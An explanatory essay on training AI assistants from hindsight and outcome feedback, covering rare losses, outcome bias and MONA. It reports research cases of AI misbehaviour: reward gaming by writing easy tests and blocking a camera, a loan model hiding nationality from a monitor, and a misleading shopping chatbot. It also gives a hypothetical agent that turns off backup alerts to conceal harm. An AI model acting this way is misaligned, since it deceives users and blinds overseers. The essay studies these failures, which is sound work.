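For the human test, Liang and colleagues recruited 200 people online and used ten shopping scenarios. Half consulted a chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and the rest consulted one trained on hindsight feedback. Participants chose questions from a short menu, read replies the chatbot had generated in advance, decided what to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and participants rated the service again. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers counted returns as regret.

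| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings were nearly identical, but their second ratings differed by more than a point. A developer who collected only the first ratings would not have known that one chatbot was much worse.

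This is much better evidence that bad outcomes lower people's ratings than the two-week browser study by Gebreegziabher and colleagues, which had no control group. Here both groups rated the service twice within a few minutes, and only the group with the misleading chatbot became less satisfied on average, so rating the service twice doesn't explain the drop.

However, the participants read about the outcome rather than experiencing it. They didn't need a television, spent none of their own money, and finished in about five minutes. The harm was also limited, since the worst result was a product without the right feature, which the customer could return. It was also common enough to detect clearly with 100 people per group. If a harm affected 1% of people, we'd expect only one person in each group to be affected.

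### Other work on simulated users

Liang and colleagues published their method at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026. Several other groups have since worked on using simulated users for training feedback, but they have mostly simulated how users react and paid less attention to what happens to those users later.

In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained simulated users on logs of real conversations. At each turn, a simulated user generates private thoughts and a numerical rating along with its reply. When the researchers used these ratings as the reward for training an assistant, the results matched those from a separate AI judge and needed less than half the computing power. But the ratings are still immediate, so a simulated user would presumably be pleased with Answer A as soon as the disk had free space.

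*World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a recommendation agent that learns from simulated engagement. Over ten simulated rounds, it received more reward than the alternatives, but the simulator it had trained with also calculated that reward. The paper calls the simulator a useful proxy, "not an oracle for deterministic human behavior". Even a perfect prediction of engagement wouldn't show whether a recommendation benefited the user.

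In *MIMESIS* (2026), researchers trained simulated users as practice partners for AI agents and tested the results on a panel of nine simulated users. They acknowledge that they had not tested whether the benefits carry over to people. Their measures also don't cover users' trust, autonomy or long-term welfare. They warn that simulators built on different models may share biases, so agreement among all nine is weaker evidence than it seems.

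### What happens to a rare loss

Suppose the simulator is perfect and each rater sees one simulated outcome per answer. Raters give Answer A a 5 when nothing goes wrong and a 1 when the folder disappears. Answer B is safe but tedious, and always gets a 4.

A's average rating is 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.96, so A looks almost perfect. If raters compare the two answers instead, A wins 99% of the pairs, which gives it a 4.6-point lead (ln 99). A has the same lead when raters follow the answer themselves and vote on the result, and collecting more labels doesn't change it.

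| Risk of losing the folder | A's average result in hours | A's average rating (B gets 4) | A's share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | +0.5 | 4.996 | 99.9% |
| 1% | −4 | 4.96 | 99% |
| 10% | −49 | 4.6 | 90% |
| 25% | −124 | 4 | 75% |
| 50% | −249 | 3 | 50% |

Measured in hours, A is worse than B once the risk exceeds 0.2%. But A's average rating falls below B's only when the risk exceeds 25%, and A loses the vote only when the risk exceeds 50%. To bring A's average rating down to B's at a risk of 1%, raters would have to give the loss −95 on a scale from 1 to 5.

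The mistake arises when raters turn each outcome into a separate vote, not from the definition of hindsight value, which averages over all outcomes and correctly gives −4 for Answer A. The theorem by Liang and colleagues assumes raters who follow a formula like Bradley and Terry's. If we apply that formula to hours, with one hour worth one point, raters who see the hour saved choose A 73% of the time, and those who see the loss almost never do. Overall, A gets 72% of the votes. If the same raters judged A by its average result, it would get 2%.

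The simulated outcome is what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context. They prove that no method can always recover the ranking of options by average utility from comparisons of this kind, even with unlimited data. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes RLHF as a form of implicit voting. In this case, each of 100 possible futures in effect counts as one vote, and A gets 99 of them.

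### Simulating more losses

An obvious fix is to make the simulator produce the loss more often, as in importance sampling. Developers generate the rare event on purpose, then reduce the weight of each case so that the total matches the event's true frequency. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) lists importance sampling and extrapolation as the usual ways to estimate the risk of rare events.

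Suppose half of the simulated runs of Answer A destroy the folder. Without any correction, A's average rating is 3 and B wins. But A would also get a 3 if the true risk were one in 10,000, when it is the better answer. To correct for this, developers multiply each safe run by 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 and each loss by 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. The average becomes

0.5 × 1.98 × 5 + 0.5 × 0.02 × 1 = 4.96

Oversampling with reweighting estimates the average rating more reliably, but it doesn't solve the earlier problem, which was the average itself.

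Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026) found a similar failure in *TAP* when they trained AI agents to use tools. In one of their motivating examples, which is very close to the disk question, an agent asked to free up space may delete files the user still needs. Acting immediately in their tasks usually works but occasionally causes serious harm, while checking first slightly reduces the reward every time. The harmful situation arises in roughly 10% of cases. The researchers raised this to 40% in training and reweighted the results to match the true rate. The simulated environment supplied the rewards, without human raters.

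They then trained three models with GRPO, a common method that reinforces answers with above-average rewards. All three became less safe. On one set of tasks, the share of dangerous situations in which Qwen3-8B caused harm rose from 31% to 86%. Their training had included plenty of harm, but acting immediately still had the higher average reward.

### Rating by magnitude

If raters reported hours instead of stars, A's average would be the correct −4, as it is when real users report their gains and losses, and B would rank higher. With fewer than 500 simulated runs, a single loss makes the average negative, so 299 runs give a 95% chance of the right ranking. Oversampling also becomes useful, because deliberately including a few losses and weighting them correctly gives −4 without hundreds of uneventful runs.

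Some theory supports this. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a model fitted to numerical utilities by least squares learns the average utility, even without access to the hidden context. A 1-to-5 rating is also numerical, but it can't show how much worse losing 500 hours is than having a slow afternoon.

Whitfill and Slocum, who asked raters how much they would pay for the better answer, similarly object that a 5 on a rating scale isn't five times as good as a 1. They also ran a small test in which raters said directly which of two models they preferred overall. Training on the amounts raters would pay favoured the preferred model in 90% of cases, compared with 83% for training on plain preferences. The test didn't involve rare losses, and the raters only stated what they would pay.

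An upper limit on the reported amounts could bring the original problem back. At a 1% risk, the average turns against A only if the reported loss is more than 99 times the reported value of the saved hour. Whitfill and Slocum had raters work within a fixed total budget, which might not allow such a large difference.

The training method can also discard magnitudes that raters have reported correctly. GRPO has the model write a group of answers to the same request, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose a group contains four copies of Answer A and four of Answer B, with rewards in hours. If no folder is lost, each A gets +1 and each B gets −1. If one A destroys the folder, that copy gets −2.65 and the other seven answers get about +0.38 each. A loss of 50,000 hours would also give −2.65. Since 96% of groups contain no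 loss, A gets +0.95 on average, and training makes A more common even though every reward is accurate.

Dong and colleagues confirmed that larger penalties don't solve this. On their own set of tasks, Qwen3-8B caused harm in 91.6% of dangerous situations before training and 99.7% after GRPO. Multiplying the penalties by eight lowered the rate only to 94.3%.

Their alternative, tail-aware post-training (TAP), concentrates training on the worst results in each group by weighting each answer in proportion to exp(−2z), where z is the answer's standardised reward. In the group with one lost folder, the answer that lost it would receive 98% of the weight. TAP reduced Qwen3-8B's harm rate to 66.5% on the same tasks and to zero on the other set, where the model learned to ask permission almost every time. The model still completed at least 94% of the safe tasks in both sets, so it hadn't just stopped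 acting.

TAP can only add weight to a loss that appears in the group, so a developer would still need to oversample a loss that has a 1% chance of occurring. TAP is also designed to make the model cautious, on the assumption that users dislike risk. This caution would suit someone with no backups, but it could lead an assistant to avoid small risks worth taking.

### Showing the whole distribution

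Developers could instead show each rater all the simulated outcomes, with their frequencies. For Answer A, the fact box in the previous section would do this. Nearly every rater who understands the frequencies will vote for B. An ordinary preference label is then good enough, because it records a judgement of the whole gamble instead of one draw from it. Showing all the outcomes also prevents outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it happened to turn out, which the next section discusses.

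The rater is now deciding from a description, so they may again give stated risks too much weight, as people usually do. This matters mainly for risks small enough to be worth taking, and showing the rater the average result should help.

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipating Social Consequences with Distributional World Models*, tested a version of this with AI agents in place of human raters. They trained a model to predict several possible responses to an action, with a probability and an outcome for each. In their example, a seller can ask for $90 or $80. A buyer will probably accept either price, so a seller who considers only the most likely response asks for $90. But if the chance of acceptance is 60% at $90 and 90% at $80, the average revenue is $54 at the higher price and $72 at the lower one, so the lower price is better.

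The full predictions also helped agents acting for customers in simulated negotiations. These agents achieved an average utility of 273, compared with 255 when the researchers gave every response the same probability and 244 when they kept only the most likely response. For Answer A, predicting only the most likely outcome would leave out the lost folder.

Even this system could easily miss a loss that has a 1% chance of happening. Pham and colleagues built their training data from 50 simulations per action, and 61% of such sets would contain no loss. In a set with exactly one loss, the estimated risk would be 2%, twice the true figure. The agents also read descriptions of only the two most likely responses, so a rare disaster would affect the numbers they saw but would not appear in the text. A screen for human raters should always describe the worst outcome, however unlikely.

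A reward model can also learn a distribution from ordinary labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues used the predicted ranges described earlier to rank answers by the score that only 1% of the predicted scores fall below. In one version, this reduced how often the reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one from 32% to 13%, with no loss of accuracy in judging helpfulness. But a fixed cut-off can miss rare losses. If Answer A destroyed the folder in 0.5% of cases, users would still lose 1.5 hours on average, but the score at the 1% cut-off would come from a satisfied user.

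Both the reweighting and the frequencies on the rater's screen depend on knowing the true risk. A simulator can show how losing a folder affects the user, but if it deletes folders too rarely, more runs won't correct the error. Developers would have to check the simulator's rate against how often real users lose folders.

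## Can feedback from real outcomes replace ratings of text?

Records of what happened to real users would show how often Answer A, the quick command, destroys a project folder, which a simulator can only estimate. Developers could also train directly on these records, an approach called outcome-based feedback because the training signal comes from what happened after someone used an answer. It works best when the result appears quickly, does little harm and is visible to the person who reports it, and the loss in the disk question meets none of these conditions.

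| Source of feedback | When it arrives | How developers train on it | What it records if Answer A deletes the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's next message | Within minutes | Make the answer's words more or less likely, depending on the reply | Usually thanks, because the user hasn't noticed yet |
| A later rating | After days or weeks | Use it as a label, like an immediate rating | A low score, if the user notices the loss and blames the command |
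| A measured result, such as a test score or hours lost | After seconds or months | Use the number as the reward | A net loss of 499 hours, if anyone measures it |
| An automatic check | At once | Reward 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail | A pass, unless the check covers the folder |

### Learning from the next message

People often reveal in their next message whether an answer was any good. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train on these replies without asking anyone for a rating. Suppose a user wants a yes or no answer to whether water is wet, the model writes "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they asked for yes or no only. The researchers show the model the original question again, this time with the complaint attached, and calculate how likely it now is to write each word of its old answer. The training signal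 for each word (strictly, each token, which may be part of a word) is

A = ln(p_after / p_before)

Here p_before is the probability the model originally assigned to the word, and p_after is the word's probability when the model is also given the reply. Training makes words with a positive A more likely and words with a negative A, such as the unwanted extra words in this example, less likely.

For the disk question, suppose the model gave the command in Answer A a 50% probability. If a user writes "thanks, that worked" and the probability rises to 60%, the signal A is ln(0.6/0.5) = 0.18. If a user writes that their project folder is gone and the probability falls to 5%, the signal is ln(0.05/0.5) = −2.30. One complaint can outweigh several thank-yous, which is an improvement on counting votes. But with 99 thank-yous for every complaint, the signals add up to about +16, so the command still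 becomes more likely. This calculation also assumes that the user who lost the folder finds out in time to complain in the same conversation.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small open models on about 14,000 real conversations between users and two older OpenAI models. Other researchers had selected these conversations because they contained feedback, such as corrections and complaints. For one model, Qwen3-8B, they also tried the same number of randomly chosen conversations.

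| Benchmark | Before training | After selected conversations | After random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general helpfulness) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (maths and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

Most models improved modestly. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on maths and coding. When the researchers trained it to imitate the logged answers instead, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9, so the users' replies must have supplied the useful information. None of these benchmarks measures what happened to people who followed the answers.

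Users who don't complain have little effect on training. When the next message was about something else, the signal was close to zero and occasionally slightly positive. If someone frees up their disk and moves on to another question, the model would therefore be about as likely to suggest the same command again, or slightly more likely. The researchers couldn't use about 6,000 of the roughly 20,000 selected conversations because the user never replied to the first answer.

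The method can also adapt a model to one person. After 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the trained model beat the original in more than 85% of comparisons. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could steer a model towards unsafe behaviour in the same way, because the method can't by itself distinguish good lessons from harmful ones. For example, if a user regularly thanks an assistant for risky shortcuts, it will probably take more of them.

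### When users thank the model for a failure

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) followed small models that kept learning from their users for weeks or months. In most of the experiments, a 0.6-billion-parameter model attempted 30 tasks a day in a simulated online shop. Each night it trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successes. Kongsilp varied the judge and regularly tested the model on shopping tasks it had never practised.

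| What decided which attempts to learn from | Average test score after 14 days (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63 |
| The user's explicit verdict | 42 |
| The model's own judgement | 27 |
| The model's own judgement, with the user's words | 23 |
| No training | 14 |

The self-judging models' scores rose quickly to 55 by day 7 and then declined. In Kongsilp's year-long run, the version that also read the user's words peaked at 52 in the first week and ended at 5. A model that learned from true outcomes stayed between 55 and 64 after the first two weeks.

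The simulated users in these runs reacted plainly. Kongsilp then made them more realistic, for example by having them thank the assistant for trying before they gave up, and used a separate model to classify their reactions. This classifier mislabeled some polite goodbyes as approval. In three of five runs, the shopping model was trained on one to three of these failed attempts on the first night, and its score fell to 3 or less. A stricter classifier, which first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict, kept four of five runs between 53 and 60 for two weeks. However, it accepted only about two attempts a day, and those four runs fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60. The reason for this decline is unclear, because at least 90% of the accepted attempts were real successes.

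Even a perfect reader can't help when the user doesn't know what happened. In another set of experiments, simulated customers asked an agent to change bookings or orders but couldn't see the company's database. One customer asked the agent to cancel all their upcoming flights and thanked it, although the agent hadn't completed the task. The strict reader interpreted such thanks correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures. A model with 1.7 billion parameters that learned from this feedback went from completing 23% of its test tasks to 4% in 30 days. When the model learned from true outcomes instead, it still fell to 13%, apparently because most of its successes were airline tasks and it got worse at the others. With three runs per condition, the difference between 4% and 13% could be due to chance.

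These models were tiny and their users were simulated, and in the shop they mostly learned to complete a purchase. A large assistant might not collapse so easily. But users of Answer A are in the same position as those airline customers until they look for the missing folder.

Kongsilp suggests learning from what users do later, such as returning a product or cancelling a booking, because people are less likely to be polite in their actions than in their words. For the disk question, a developer could look for users who restore files from a backup soon after running the command. This would miss users without a backup, who have lost the most.

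### Training on measured results

Tutoring is a better setting for outcome-based feedback, because a test can show whether a student has learned something even if the student can't tell. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues, 2025) describes a system used by CK-12, a non-profit that provides free online courses. When a student gets a practice question wrong, the system shows a hint, definitions or other help, and the student tries again.

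Human experts had written about 43,000 pieces of help for some 10,000 questions. Using data from one million students, the system learned which help worked best for each question, based on results such as whether students got their second attempt right and whether they completed the practice session. In a live test covering 166,000 sessions, students did significantly better with the help the system chose than with help chosen at random.

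Nobody had to rate the hints, but the researchers still had to choose which result to reward. The help that most improved the second attempt wasn't always best for later questions. For example, a hint that nearly gives away the answer could help more with the second attempt than with later questions. The researchers also needed a lot of data. Schmucker and colleagues had hundreds of observations for individual pieces of help, while an earlier experiment they cite had about 6.5 for each piece and barely beat random selection. Even in 300 observations, a harm with a 1% probability would appear only about three times.

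Results that take months to appear are harder to train on. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI tutor in a five-month programming course at ten high schools in Taipei. All the students had the same lessons and chatbot. For a random half, the system also chose the difficulty of each practice problem, based on the student's earlier attempts and conversations with the chatbot. The other half worked through a fixed sequence of problems. Among the 770 students in the analysis, those with personalised problems scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a final exam taken without AI.

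The tutor learned from practice sessions rather than exam results, because one score per student after five months would have been a slow and sparse signal. The exam showed whether this training had helped. Developers of general assistants could similarly train on quick feedback and use randomised trials to check whether it leads to good results later.

When an AI agent takes many steps, a pass or fail at the end also doesn't show which step was responsible. *From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that common training methods give every step the same credit, so they can reinforce useless steps in a successful run. Credit becomes less reliable as tasks get longer, because a later mistake can spoil the result of a good early step. The paper's method groups steps with similar meanings and favours those that are typical of successful runs, which made training more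 stable. It probably wouldn't expose the command in Answer A, which would appear in 99 successful runs for every failure.

### Long-term measurement and privacy

Some harms only become visible over many conversations. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who mentions signs of poor mental health ten times. This may be curiosity if it all happens in one conversation, but it may be a sign of growing danger if it is spread over ten weekly conversations. Someone rating only one of those weekly conversations couldn't see the pattern.

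Mitchell and colleagues propose that developers use established questionnaires to measure how people change as they use an assistant, for example in loneliness, dependence and well-being. Developers would combine randomised trials, records of everyday use and simulations of long-term use, then turn the results into rewards or limits for training. The proposal is a research agenda, and they haven't trained a model this way.

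Trials can establish causes, but they typically last only weeks, participants drop out, and people may behave differently when they know researchers are recording them. Everyday records are more natural, but a user's life changes for many reasons besides the assistant, and the companies that hold most of these records rarely share them.

Privacy is another obstacle, because a developer who wants to know whether a folder disappeared needs information about the user's computer or later conversations. Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting people revise their consent over time and using techniques such as local differential privacy, which protects individuals by adding random errors to each person's data before it leaves their device. These errors also make rare events hard to detect.

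Suppose a developer wants to show that Answer A's risk of losing a folder is above 0.2%, the point at which it becomes worse than Answer B. If the true risk is 1% and reports are accurate, about 680 uses give a 90% chance of showing this at the usual 5% significance level. If each user's device instead gives a false report a quarter of the time, so that nobody can be sure whether a particular person lost a folder, the developer needs about 100,000 reports for the same chance.

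Waiting for evidence also means letting the harm happen. In those 680 uses, about seven people would lose 500 hours of work each. If 1,000 people a day used the command and each victim took a week to notice, about 70 folders would be lost before the first complaint arrived. Waiting would be hard to justify when the harm is lost files, and much harder when it is injury or death.

### Judging a decision by its luck

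Knowing the outcome can also distort a rater's judgement. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, studied this bias in decisions where luck affected the result. They accept that outcomes can be useful evidence. A bad result may suggest that the decision-maker ignored a known danger, and repeated results can reveal an unknown risk, just as drawing cards reveals how many in a deck are red. But if we already know everything the decision-maker knew, including the odds, we can't judge from one result whether the decision was wise.

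In their first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor decided to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when they read that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the man had died. Across all the matched cases, success raised ratings by 0.70 points. This may understate the bias, because each student rated both versions and many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it.

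Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-surgery case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. Participants' ratings of the decision averaged 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a death. Most thought outcomes should count, but even among the 44 who said outcomes shouldn't, ratings were 0.75 points higher after a success. FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this as the only replication on record. Neither this experiment nor the original included people who didn't learn the outcome, so we can't tell how much success raised the ratings and how much failure lowered them.

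Outcome bias doesn't necessarily make raters too cautious overall. If 92% of operations succeed and 8% end in death, the average rating in the replication would be 0.92 × 1.78 + 0.08 × 0.68 = 1.69, only 0.09 points below the rating for a success.

It would therefore be better to count how many real users lost a folder and show raters that number in a fact box than to ask them to grade each answer by its result.

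### The case for approval in advance

Another objection to outcome-based feedback is that a model may learn to produce results that look good by methods nobody would have approved. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to prevent this, called myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent's early steps get credit for rewards that arrive later. In MONA, each step earns only its immediate reward plus an approval score, which is an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be. The overseer gives this score without seeing what the step led to.

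Suppose an agent has to free up disk space, and its reward is the number of hours that users report gaining or losing. Before it runs the quick command, it could turn off the backup program's alerts about missing files. The average reported result is −4 hours with the alerts on, but +1 with them off, if we suppose that nobody then notices a loss. Ordinary training would therefore credit the agent with five hours for turning off the alerts, although users lose just as much work. In MONA, the reward for turning them off depends only on whether the overseer approves, and the overseer has no reason to. This works even if the overseer never suspects what the agent could gain by turning off the alerts.

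Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared MONA with ordinary training in three experiments. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, which had to pass those tests. With ordinary training, the model learned to write easy tests. It earned high rewards, but its programs did badly on better tests that it hadn't seen. With MONA, it earned lower rewards but wrote better programs.

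In the loan experiment, a model summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan from the summary alone. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the model hid the nationality in the tone of the summary. It described an English applicant's finances more negatively than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality didn't catch this. The model trained with MONA didn't use nationality, and its decisions were about as accurate as they could be without it.

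In the last experiment, an agent played a simple game in which it was supposed to push one box into a hole. With ordinary training, it learned to block a camera with one of the boxes so it could collect the reward twice. With MONA, it pushed in one box as intended.

These experiments were small, and the two with language models had only two steps. But both methods used the same feedback, so the difference came from whether later rewards could influence earlier steps.

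Farquhar and colleagues also tested approval based on outcomes. In the loan task, they had a fixed model make the decision from each summary and used the result as the approval score. The trained model went back to hiding nationality in its summaries. They cite this as a warning against hindsight feedback, including the simulated outcomes that Liang and colleagues used to train a shopping assistant. Farquhar and colleagues rank an overseer's own predictions among the safest ways to produce approval scores and real outcomes as the riskiest, with simulated outcomes in between.

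However, the two papers address different failures. Liang and colleagues' chatbot misled customers within a single conversation by claiming features that products didn't have. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA can't fix deception or flattery within one step, because the answer can mislead the overseer who approves it. The shoppers who rated the misleading chatbot highly before they learned the truth were, in effect, approving its advice in advance. Approval also depends on what the overseer can foresee, so an overseer who doesn't think of the project folder would approve Answer A.

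MONA also has a drawback, since it won't teach a model good strategies that its overseers don't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, which experts thought was a blunder but turned out to be brilliant. In January 2025, they advised against using MONA on the AI systems of the time and recommended better monitoring instead. Agents have become far more capable since then.

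Developers could combine the two approaches by using past outcomes to help decide which actions to approve in advance. If incident reports show that the command in Answer A destroys a folder on 1% of machines, an overseer can reject it before the next user runs it. An agent would gain little by hiding one loss, since a single report hardly changes the reported rate. If agents hid losses routinely, however, the reported rate would be too low. Neither paper tested this combination.

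Restricting what an agent can do may prevent some harms more reliably than any feedback. Farquhar and colleagues mention preventing an agent from permanently deleting files. A user who asked the disk question could then recover the folder, although the disk would stay full until someone emptied the bin.
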